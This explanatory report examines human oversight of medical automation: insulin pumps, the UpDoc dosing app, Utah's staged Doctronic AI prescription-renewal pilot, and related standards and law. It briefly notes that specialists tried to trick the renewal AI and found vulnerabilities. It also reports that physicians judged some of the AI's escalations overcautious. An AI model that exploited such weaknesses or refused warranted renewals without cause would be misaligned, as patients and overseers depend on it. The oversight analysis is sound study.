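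A late meal dose can be worse than a missed one. Suppose a boy's lunch needs 6 units of insulin, but he remembers the dose an hour after eating, when the pump has already added 2 units in response to his rising glucose. If he takes the full 6, he gets 2 units too many. Boughton and colleagues advise users to reduce a late dose, or skip it and let the pump bring glucose down slowly.

In the survey by Everett, Shaw and colleagues, 187 of 515 automated-pump users (36%) also said they often or always ignored alarms, compared with 20% of people with only a sensor. The automated-pump users had alarms more often, with 49% having them several times a day, compared with 32% of sensor-only users. The sensor and pump each have their own alarms, and some are false, such as when a sleeper lies on the sensor and it reports low glucose. As with sepsis alerts, ignoring an alarm may be reasonable, and the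 survey did not record how many of the ignored alarms were correct.

Ignoring a high-glucose alarm is most dangerous when the infusion set has failed. The algorithm keeps increasing the dose, and a user who trusts the pump to fix the problem may wait for hours while no insulin reaches the body. In *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, blocked infusion sets caused four of the six high-glucose episodes that needed advice by phone.

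### Safer ways to intervene

Designers can let users ask for more or less insulin while the algorithm stays in control. CamAPS FX has a Boost button, which makes the algorithm assume that insulin needs are about 35% higher than usual, and an Ease-off button, which raises the target and reduces dosing. In both modes, the algorithm keeps responding to glucose. In *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″*, Royston, Bergford and colleagues (2024) analysed a year of data from 7,464 users. The typical user pressed Boost about four times a week, for around an hour each time, and spent almost no time below 70 mg/dL while it was on.

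That result is only partly reassuring, because glucose averaged 229 mg/dL when users turned Boost on and so had a long way to fall before it became low. Insulin also keeps working for hours after Boost ends, but the researchers classified each reading by whether Boost was on at that moment. They would have counted a low that Boost caused two hours after it ended as a low without Boost. The only severe hypoglycaemia with Boost on happened to someone who had started it shortly after manually taking too much correction insulin. Boost is therefore probably safer when used instead of manual corrections than on top of them.

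A dose calculator that subtracts all active insulin, including the algorithm's, would have prevented nearly half of the overdose in the worked example. At 2:05 it would have suggested 1.4 units instead of 2.8, and less if it also allowed for insulin that the algorithm was about to give. Clinicians can also raise the glucose level above which the calculator suggests a correction. The Italian position statement *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* suggests this for users of SmartAdjust, the algorithm in the Omnipod 5 pump, if their own corrections cause lows.

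The remedy for missed and badly estimated meals is to ask less of the user, because people find carbohydrate counting hard. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* cites research in which people overestimated 49% of small meals and underestimated 64% of large ones. In *Comprehensive Analysis of the Real Lifestyles of T1D Patients*, educated patients stopped trusting the dose calculator after their own incorrect carbohydrate entries led to wrong doses.

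Simpler meal entries are somewhat less accurate. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a randomised trial in which adolescents using the 780G either counted carbohydrate or chose one of three fixed meal sizes. Those who counted spent 80.3% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.5% for those who chose a size, a difference of about an hour and a half a day. The fixed sizes are still likely to be the better choice for a teenager who would otherwise enter nothing. *Fully closed-loop systems* reports that some open-source systems respond even to meals that nobody has entered. These systems still have to wait for glucose to rise, and they may give too much insulin if they respond to a rise with another cause as if it were a meal.

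Boughton and colleagues recommend turning off alarms that do not protect the user and giving safety alarms their own sound. If glucose rises while the pump is delivering maximum insulin, the pump could also treat this as a possible infusion failure and prompt the user to test for ketones. These changes are meant to keep users from overlooking the few alarms that need a quick response.

### Going back to manual control

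The user has to take over when the sensor fails or ketones appear. The 670G can also leave automated mode if it reaches its maximum basal delivery after a missed meal dose. As Bainbridge would have predicted, people therefore have to dose by hand when conditions are abnormal and they are out of practice.

The manual settings may also be out of date. In the system that Royston and colleagues studied in young people, the pump used its preset basal rates only when automation was off, so a wrong rate had no effect until then. Over four years, the insulin given for each 10 g of carbohydrate more than doubled, from 0.6 to 1.3 units, so a teenager who had never updated the basal rates could get far too little insulin in manual mode. The pump could prevent this by suggesting new manual rates based on recent automated doses. With Control-IQ and the Medtronic systems, preset rates also affect automated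 delivery, so errors in them should show up sooner.

In intensive care, nurses oversee the pumps. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* used four scenarios, with infusion pumps at different levels of automation and autonomy, to explore what people thought about risk, handover and accident investigation. The researchers analysed the whole clinical system, including staff, prescriptions and records, because the tasks around a pump change when it becomes more autonomous.

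The project's guidance, the University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction*, divides handover into decisions about when to hand over, to whom, with what information, and how. In its main example, an insulin pump predicts that it will lose control of a patient's glucose, so it sounds an alarm, puts an alert in the patient's record and prompts the nurse to take over. The nurse can see the reason for the handover, the insulin given so far and the pump's forecast, which is much more useful than an alarm that only signals the end of automated mode.

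But the pump can hand over control only if it detects that it is reaching its limits. In another of York's examples, a patient with sepsis needs tighter glucose control than usual, and the pump does not detect this. No handover would occur, so the patient depends on a nurse who has learned how the pump can fail and checks its explanation. In a third example, the pump changes its dosing scale when it is only 70% confident and displays an "uncertainty marker". If the marker appeared at every doubtful decision, nurses might soon ignore it. These examples are illustrations and do not measure how well nurses respond.

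When a pump is used at home, there is usually no nurse to alert. A parent may be asleep, and the patient may be too confused by low glucose to act. *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People* notes that school-age children often depend on a changing group of adults who know little about diabetes. York's question of whom to hand over to therefore needs an answer before the child goes to school. Under the British guideline, hospital staff should treat an incapacitated patient's low glucose as usual and remove the pump if the low glucose persists. They must restart insulin once glucose is normal, to prevent ketoacidosis. A teacher or babysitter would need a similarly simple plan.

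### Training the overseer

Training helps make an automated pump safe, since the manufacturer cannot assume a clinician will be present. Boughton and colleagues recommend that clinicians teach how each system calculates insulin, which settings the user can adjust and when to return to manual control. Users should also check how much insulin the algorithm has given before they add a correction dose or treat low blood glucose.

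Clinicians can easily misjudge which users will need the most help. In a study of newly diagnosed adolescents, Boughton and colleagues saw some users who were good with technology interfere in ways that could worsen their glucose control. Others whom staff had expected to struggle did well because they let the system run. Although this was a clinical observation rather than a measured comparison, it is a good reason not to reserve pumps for people who seem good with technology.

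Some people stop using automation altogether. *Closed-loop systems* reports that 33% of adults gave up the 670G within 12 months and 30% of children within six months. They blamed sensor errors, alarms and having to calibrate the sensor with finger-prick tests. The newer 780G has fixed many of these problems. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, 10 of 71 children stopped, and average time in automated mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months. Not all of this disuse is under-reliance, since giving up a pump that wakes the family every night may be sensible.

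Better preparation might keep more people on automation. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* followed patients who had previously injected insulin and used only the sensor for the first seven days. After a year, nobody had dropped out and the pumps were in automated mode 85.6% of the time. The programme selected its patients, so the result cannot be credited to the training alone. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness*, users of Loop, an open-source system, had it running at least 83% of the time, but people who build their own system are unusually motivated.

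Clinics can use pump data to decide who needs more training. *Hybrid Closed Loop Overcomes the Impact of Missed or Suboptimal Meal Boluses* identified missed doses by looking for mealtimes with no bolus and a sharp rise in glucose. This method detected every missed dose in 20 children who had admitted to missing them, but that result does not show how often it would give false alarms. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* suggests that exits from automated mode in the first one to three months may also be an early sign of problems.

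### UpDoc: dose instructions within a clinician's plan

In December 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. McGuireWoods, a law firm, reports that the company announced the clearance in June 2026 and described UpDoc as the first medical software in which a large language model talks to patients. Patients report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses by voice, chat or keypad, and the app replies with instructions. According to Steptoe's *The FDA cleared its first patient-facing LLM*, the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The same inputs should therefore always give the same dose, and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires this to remain true after updates.

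UpDoc has less autonomy than a pump, because the patient injects the insulin and can refuse a dose. It also adjusts doses over days instead of minutes. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for adjustment. By default, each adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%, and increases can occur every 3 to 10 days. Decreases can occur daily, but repeated decreases trigger a clinician review. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and displays a message to seek medical attention.

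Even with the 20% limit, five increases three days apart could raise a dose from 20 units to about 50 in roughly two weeks. The older system to which the FDA compared UpDoc allows increases no more than once a week. The clinician's maximum dose is therefore an important safeguard, and a clinic should not set it much higher than the patient is likely to need.

A fixed algorithm also depends on accurate reports. If a patient skips injections but says she took them, her glucose stays high and the app may raise the dose. If she then injects the full dose, it may be too much. A clinician who compared reported doses with pharmacy refills could notice the problem, but one who checked only that the app had followed the plan would miss it.

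UpDoc's maker did no clinical testing for the clearance. It tested the software, and a human-factors study found that patients and clinicians could perform the critical tasks safely. Such a study can identify a confusing screen, but it does not show whether patients still report their symptoms and doses accurately after six months. Clinics also need to decide who responds when the app locks, and how quickly, because the patient still needs insulin in the meantime.

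## Prescription renewals in Utah: autonomy granted in stages

UpDoc changes a dose within a plan that a clinician wrote for the patient. In a pilot that Utah launched in January 2026, software from the telehealth company Doctronic decides whether to renew a prescription that a clinician wrote earlier. Physicians review every renewal at first and are later due to review only a sample, so the same AI would move from a low autonomy level to a high one while patients are using it.

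Utah normally requires a licensed prescriber to authorise a renewal. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive such rules so that companies can test AI under its supervision, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), describes the pilot as the country's first state-approved programme in which an AI can legally take part in renewal decisions.

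### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The signed agreement, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out each step. The patient proves her identity and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph, then checks Surescripts, a source of pharmacy dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose has changed, the case goes to a physician.

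The AI then asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent changes in health and any blood tests the drug requires. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and they must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

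The list of eligible drugs had 191 entries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The list includes statins, blood pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives, but also blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. Controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics are not eligible.

Each prescription carries a label showing that it came from an AI, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician. This check is useful because a local pharmacist may know the patient and the other drugs she takes. But the pharmacist did not take part in the interview, so if a patient on a blood thinner did not tell the AI about unusual bruising, the pharmacist will learn of it only by asking.

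### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the prescription has gone out |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase 1 the physician is in the loop, and a wrong renewal reaches the patient only if the physician also misses the error. In phases 2 and 3 the physician is on the loop, and any review comes after the prescription. A late review can still help, because a physician who finds a mistake a week into a 90-day supply can stop the remaining 83 days of treatment, but a week may be too long for a patient who has started to bleed. State officials have promised review "soon after" a phase 2 prescription, but the agreement sets no deadline.

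News reports differ on what the figure of 250 counts. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the agreement applies the figure to "the first 250 patients processed through the system", with no separate count for any class. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase 2, but the agreement requires review of all of them.

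The difference between 250 renewals per drug class and 250 patients in total matters most for the riskier drugs. The agreement's list sorts drugs into at least nine classes, so 250 renewals in each would be at least 2,250. With 250 patients in total, some drugs will hardly appear. The blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel are three of the list's 191 entries. If patients asked for every drug equally often, about four of the first 250 would be taking one of them. The real number may be higher because these drugs are common, but a good record with statins would still be poor evidence that the AI can renew blood thinners safely.

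The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold. In April, state officials wrote that the company had to demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase 2. That wording leaves the officials a lot of discretion, and outsiders can't tell which results would keep Doctronic in phase 1.

### Five months of results

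In May the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 69% of the escalations appropriate. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. For every 1,000 requests, those percentages would give these counts:

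| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated the case | 193 | 87 | 280 |

When physicians disagreed with a renewal, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result, while in the escalations they disagreed with, they thought the AI was too cautious. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy welcomed this caution in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it.

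The company's figure rises from 91% to 97% of recommended renewals if it includes every renewal that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first did not approve renewal, so this way of counting can only raise the figure. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the recommended renewals.

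### What the reviewing physicians could see

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who had an interest in the pilot's success. They judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient gave a wrong answer, a physician could reason well from that information and still approve an inappropriate renewal. The physicians could ask for more information, but only if they noticed that something was missing.

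The physicians were also reviewing a decision the AI had already made. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's after seeing it, and some abandoned correct judgements. A physician who reads "renewal appropriate" above a tidy summary may also be inclined to agree.

An agreement rate of 91% is therefore compatible with very different error rates. The AI might have been right every time, with physicians objecting needlessly to 9% of the renewals. Or it might have been wrong in 15% of them, with physicians catching 60% of its mistakes, which is also 9% of the renewals, and the other 6% going to the pharmacy with a physician's approval. These numbers are invented, but the published percentages cannot rule out either case. If agreement rises in later months, the AI may have improved or the physicians may have become complacent.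 Having physicians decide before they see the AI's answer would give much better evidence.

Another of the state's arguments, reported in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, is that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair standard for a task on which competent physicians differ, but two physicians who read the same incomplete interview can agree and both be wrong.

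### The rule of three

Suppose physicians reviewed 250 renewals perfectly and found no serious errors. The AI could still make serious errors, because a rare error might not occur in 250 cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It uses the same mathematics as the audit sizes for ChestLink, but calculates the error rate from the number of cases.

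| Renewals reviewed with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors in 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

The true rate could be far below these limits. But a state hoping to offer AI renewals to hundreds of thousands of people would want to rule out a rate of 1.2%, and phase 1 is too small to do that.

The calculation also favors the pilot because it counts all 250 requests, although a dangerous renewal can occur only when the AI recommends one. If the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, there would be about 180 recommended renewals, and the limit would be 1.7%. Patients who renew several drugs add more decisions, but those decisions are not independent, since one misunderstood medical history can affect all of them.

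Reviewers also miss some errors. If they catch a share c of serious errors, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × c), so if physicians who catch half of the errors find none in 250 cases, that rules out only rates above 2.4%. Even if reviewers caught every error, finding one serious error in 250 cases would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.9%.

In phase 3, problems would be harder to find. Suppose the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and made a serious error in three of them. A random 5% sample would have about a 14% chance of including at least one of the three, and a 10% sample about a 27% chance. Reviewing every blood thinner renewal and a small share of allergy tablet renewals would probably find more harm than a random sample of the same size.

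About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Physicians were approving every prescription, so the incident record shows how safe the AI and the physicians were together, not how safe the AI would be alone. The page also reports that outside specialists tried to trick the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The state considers harm to typical users unlikely and notes that the system has hard stops for controlled substances.

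### The medical board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that the state had told them about the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that each renewal requires a clinician to look for side effects, new interactions and signs that the drug no longer works, so renewals are not routine paperwork. They said patients who skip this step may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

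The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was already approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals, and they kept the power to change or cancel the pilot.

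This answers the board's concern about phase 1, but not its concern about what happens once physicians stop approving each renewal. The American College of Physicians raised the same objection in its own letter, arguing that a renewal request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review would become episodic rather than continuous.

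The board compares the AI with a physician who reassesses the patient at every renewal, while state officials have pointed to the covering clinician who works through a queue of requests and barely looks at recent test results. If most renewals already happen the second way, an AI that asks eight sets of questions might be an improvement. The state acknowledges that there is little national data on how thoroughly clinicians review renewals, so neither side can show which comparison is more accurate. A study in which independent physicians assessed ordinary renewals alongside the AI's would help a great deal.

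### Missing health records

A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not her kidney function, her blood pressure or a new diagnosis. Critics argued that Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's electronic health record before renewing anything. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) rejected this requirement in a memorandum on 6 May.

Its main argument was that many people already get renewals without a full record. Telehealth clinicians often lack one, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without reaching the prescriber. Requiring a full record would also exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients, on their first or second visit, to share their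 records or book a free video appointment. Patients could refuse both, and the company would record why.

The Office acknowledged that its comparisons were weak, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and an emergency physician can examine her. It also accepted that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

The memorandum's argument that records would add only modest safety is less convincing. It assumes that drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring are already excluded, but the agreement's list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant. The Office also proposed requiring laboratory results for the blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. For other drugs, if a patient declines to share her records, the AI has to rely largely on what she says about her tests.

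The extra rules for higher-risk drugs are sensible. Before renewing a blood thinner, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and any case with a worrying answer would go to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. The Office also recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised parts of the list. The state's clinical reviewers had left flecainide on the list before launch, which supports the medical board's complaint that the state should have consulted it earlier.

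### Scope creep and the company's plans

In a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary on the pilot, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford University, raised the issue of scope creep, the gradual extension of a system beyond what its overseers originally examined. According to TechTarget, she is concerned that once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to make significant changes with much less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Mello also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a patient is harmed. The state has since put her on its advisory group for healthcare AI.

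Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company had been "very conservative" with its first list of drugs and hoped to add diabetes medications and GLP-1 drugs, which people use for diabetes and weight loss, once the system had proved safe. His co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many of its escalations too cautious.

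In the table of 1,000 requests, physicians thought 87 escalations were unnecessary and 193 were justified. Tuning the system to be less cautious would let it approve some of the 87, but probably some of the 193 too. The cases closest to the threshold may be mostly harmless, but only a new round of reviews would show whether they are.

The agreement offers some protection by barring Doctronic from renewing drugs that are not on the list and requiring written approval from the Office's director for changes to the plan. But the phases count patients from the launch, while the agreement provides for regular updates to the AI. A version released after the 250th patient could therefore be judged on an older version's record. Restarting phase 1 for each new class of drugs or significant change to the model would make scope creep much harder.

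The company bases its case on the harm from missed medication. Pavelle cites 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. That 30% includes people who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal would not help much. Access is a problem in Utah, though, where all but five counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas.

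Oskowitz has also called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review, but the evidence does not support this. Doctronic points to its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Urgent care differs from renewing a drug for a chronic illness, and agreement with clinicians cannot show that the AI is safer than they are. The state acknowledged on its status page that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet, because most of the relevant measurements were due in later phases.

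### The pilot in autumn 2026

Nine months after launch, a physician still had to approve every renewal, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Early headlines about an AI that renews prescriptions by itself therefore described a phase the program had not yet reached. The state has begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data and set up a joint working group with the medical board. It has also dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The agreement, signed in October 2025, was for 12 months and could be extended once, by up to a year.

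The FDA has stayed out of the dispute. In January it declined to comment and said the matter was outside its purview. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Declining to intervene is different from granting authorisation, which LumineticsCore and UpDoc had to obtain. Utah can waive only its own rules, so the FDA could still decide that the software is a medical device that needs its approval.

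In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots that extend the staged approach to other companies, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health will issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Physicians will check the prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before they go out and those for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% of cases each month. Nolla's review groups are smaller than Doctronic's, which is reasonable because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

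Nolla's agreement also requires the AI to meet two standards before it can advance. It must agree with reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who should not get the drug. Doctronic would pass or fail the first test depending on whether its 97% or 91% figure is used, so the state needs to specify how to count a disagreement. A company can also pass that test more easily if its reviewers object less often. Utah has partly dealt with this by having a physician chosen by the medical board oversee Nolla's reviews.

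The hard-stop test is stricter in principle, but 100 patients may include very few who should not get the drug. If there were ten and the AI caught them all, it could still miss up to about a quarter of such patients in later use.

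## What device standards, law and liability require of the overseer

Utah could waive its own rules on who may authorise a renewal, but the makers and users of medical AI are also subject to safety standards and device law, and they can be sued if a patient is harmed. Standards apply mainly to the manufacturer. European law will also place duties on the hospital, and malpractice claims usually concern the clinician. All three are based on the assumption that a person can catch the AI's mistakes.

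### How a manufacturer counts on the overseer

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and many regulators recognise it. The manufacturer starts with the device's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that could be predicted from ordinary human behaviour. It then identifies hazards (potential sources of harm) and works out how each could harm a patient. It estimates each risk from the probability and severity of harm, and reduces any unacceptable risk. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer has to collect information about its use and revisit the analysis if the risks have changed.

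For software that checks head scans for bleeding, the hazard is a "no bleeding" label on a scan that shows a bleed. A foreseeable misuse is a tired radiologist signing the report without reading the images. An emergency doctor may then give a clot-dissolving drug to a patient who is bleeding, and the harm is brain damage.

A manufacturer that relies on a radiologist to prevent harm from the AI's errors is using her as a risk control. ISO 14971 ranks safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, with information and training last. An instruction in the manual to check every scan is therefore among the weakest controls.

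The strength of that control depends on the overseer's catch rate (c):

errors that reach patients = errors the AI makes × (1 − c)

If the software misses five bleeds in every 1,000 scans and radiologists catch 90% of them, one missed bleed gets through in every 2,000 scans. If the catch rate falls to 60%, four times as many get through, but a manufacturer that tested only the software would not notice because the software has not changed.

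### What the guides to machine learning add

Two guides explain how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning without changing its requirements. British and American standards bodies produced the earlier one, BSI/AAMI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023). Its international successor is ISO/TS 24971-2; national standards bodies voted on the final draft, ISO (2025), until November 2025, and it then moved to publication. Both guides include a clause on identifying characteristics related to safety. Overtrust belongs there because it affects how many errors the user misses.

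The BSI/AAMI guide describes autonomy as a system's potential to modify its processes and outputs as it learns, with reduced or no clinician oversight. The ISO guide describes it as the ability to generate treatment options, select the best one and carry it out. The system may do this without direct user action, "but only with human oversight".

The newer description is more useful to a hospital because a program that clears X-rays by itself but never changes after installation would hardly count as autonomous under the older one. However, "human oversight" could mean approving every case or only auditing a few each month.

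Each guide has an Annex D on autonomy. The older annex describes a possible way to adapt the risk categories of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. Those categories combine the seriousness of the patient's condition with the importance of the software's information to the decision. They range from software that informs the care of a mild condition to software that diagnoses or treats a critical one. The scheme was written for software that gives someone information, so it needs adapting for a device that acts by itself. The annex in ISO's draft, "Considerations for MLMD having a level of autonomy", covers machine-learning medical devices. It is about two pages long and is informative, meaning it contains no requirements.

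ISO's draft covers only machine learning. Its scope mentions risks from data management, bias, information security, training and testing, but not risks particular to large language models, such as fluent but false answers or a tendency to agree with the user. The maker of a medical chatbot would probably need other guidance for those risks.

### Article 14 and the hospital's duties

The EU's AI Act generally treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body, as ChestLink does. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. It lists five things an overseer must be able to do. For the breast-screening software in the MASAI trial, they might look like this:

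| The overseer must be able to | Example in breast screening |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice that the share of women with a score of 10 has suddenly fallen |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Know that a low score may make her search less carefully |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that only about one in 14 women with a score of 10 had cancer |
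| Disregard or override the output | Recall a woman with a score of 2 who has reported a lump |
| Intervene or stop the system | Return to standard double reading after a faulty update |

The duty concerning automation bias is the hardest to turn into protection. A manufacturer can warn users about the bias in the manual, but the physicians in the Lahore trial followed wrong advice despite their AI training. Good design probably has to provide more of the protection. Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* gives the example of an interface that lets users understand and override the AI's output.

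Article 14 also requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It does not expressly require a person to approve every output of a medical device. Leiden's view that the Act requires a physician to validate ChestLink's results therefore seems stricter than Article 14's wording, although Dutch law may still require that validation.

Hogan Lovells explains that the hospital, as the "deployer", must itself ensure that the people it assigns to oversight have the necessary competence, training and authority. A night radiologist who suspects that an update has gone wrong lacks the authority to oversee the system properly if only a committee can switch it off. Competence can also fade, and the Act sets no interval for checking whether an endoscopist or radiologist can still do the task unaided.

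Medical devices will come under these duties later than the original Act provided. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the date for high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The date is 2 December 2027 for what Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls "stand-alone" systems, in fields such as employment and education. Software that is itself a medical device generally falls under the 2028 date even if it runs on an ordinary computer, so the "stand-alone" label could mislead a hospital. Systems already on the market are exempt, generally until their design changes significantly, so some hospitals may use devices not covered by the new duties well after 2028.

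The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty, which applies to providers and deployers of any AI system. They previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller organisations. The separate duty to assign competent overseers to high-risk systems remains.

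In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from most of the AI Act. The political agreement on the Omnibus, reached in May 2026, did not adopt that proposal, but the Commission can still limit particular AI Act duties where other product law offers equivalent protection. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for human oversight unless the EU's Medical Device Regulation changes, because that regulation has no human oversight requirement of its own.

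### Independent review under FDA guidance

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software can determine whether it is a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
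- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

ChestLink, LumineticsCore and polyp detection software analyse images, so they are devices no matter how well someone oversees them. Software that gives recommendations to patients is also a device.

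The FDA (2026) revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January and replaced that version on 29 January. The guidance is not binding but shows how the agency interprets the law. The FDA considers that software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency previously placed this limit under the third criterion. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed, and notes that the FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

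In the FDA's examples, the agency regulates software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, but may not regulate similar software that predicts a patient's longer-term risk. It would probably regulate a sepsis alert that calls for treatment within hours.

The FDA describes automation bias as a cause of errors of both commission and omission, and argues that it increases in urgent situations, when users have too little time to consider other information. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues only partly supports this, because a countdown made wrong estimates worse but did not make harmful reversals more common. Having time is not enough to prevent the bias, since the physicians in Lahore still showed it with more than 12 minutes per vignette.

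To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, the data it needs, how it works and how they validated it. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data. A nurse could then see, for example, that a low sepsis score was calculated without a blood count.

But showing people the basis for an answer does not ensure that they will reject a bad one, as Khanna and colleagues' experiment with explanations showed. The FDA's test concerns what the software enables a clinician to do. The agency notes that some developers may need usability testing, but it does not ask for a minimum rate at which clinicians catch errors.

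The current guidance also relaxes the FDA's position on software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A clinician may find it easier to accept a single recommendation without thinking than to do so when she has to choose from a list. The guidance includes no comparison of the two formats to support the FDA's choice.

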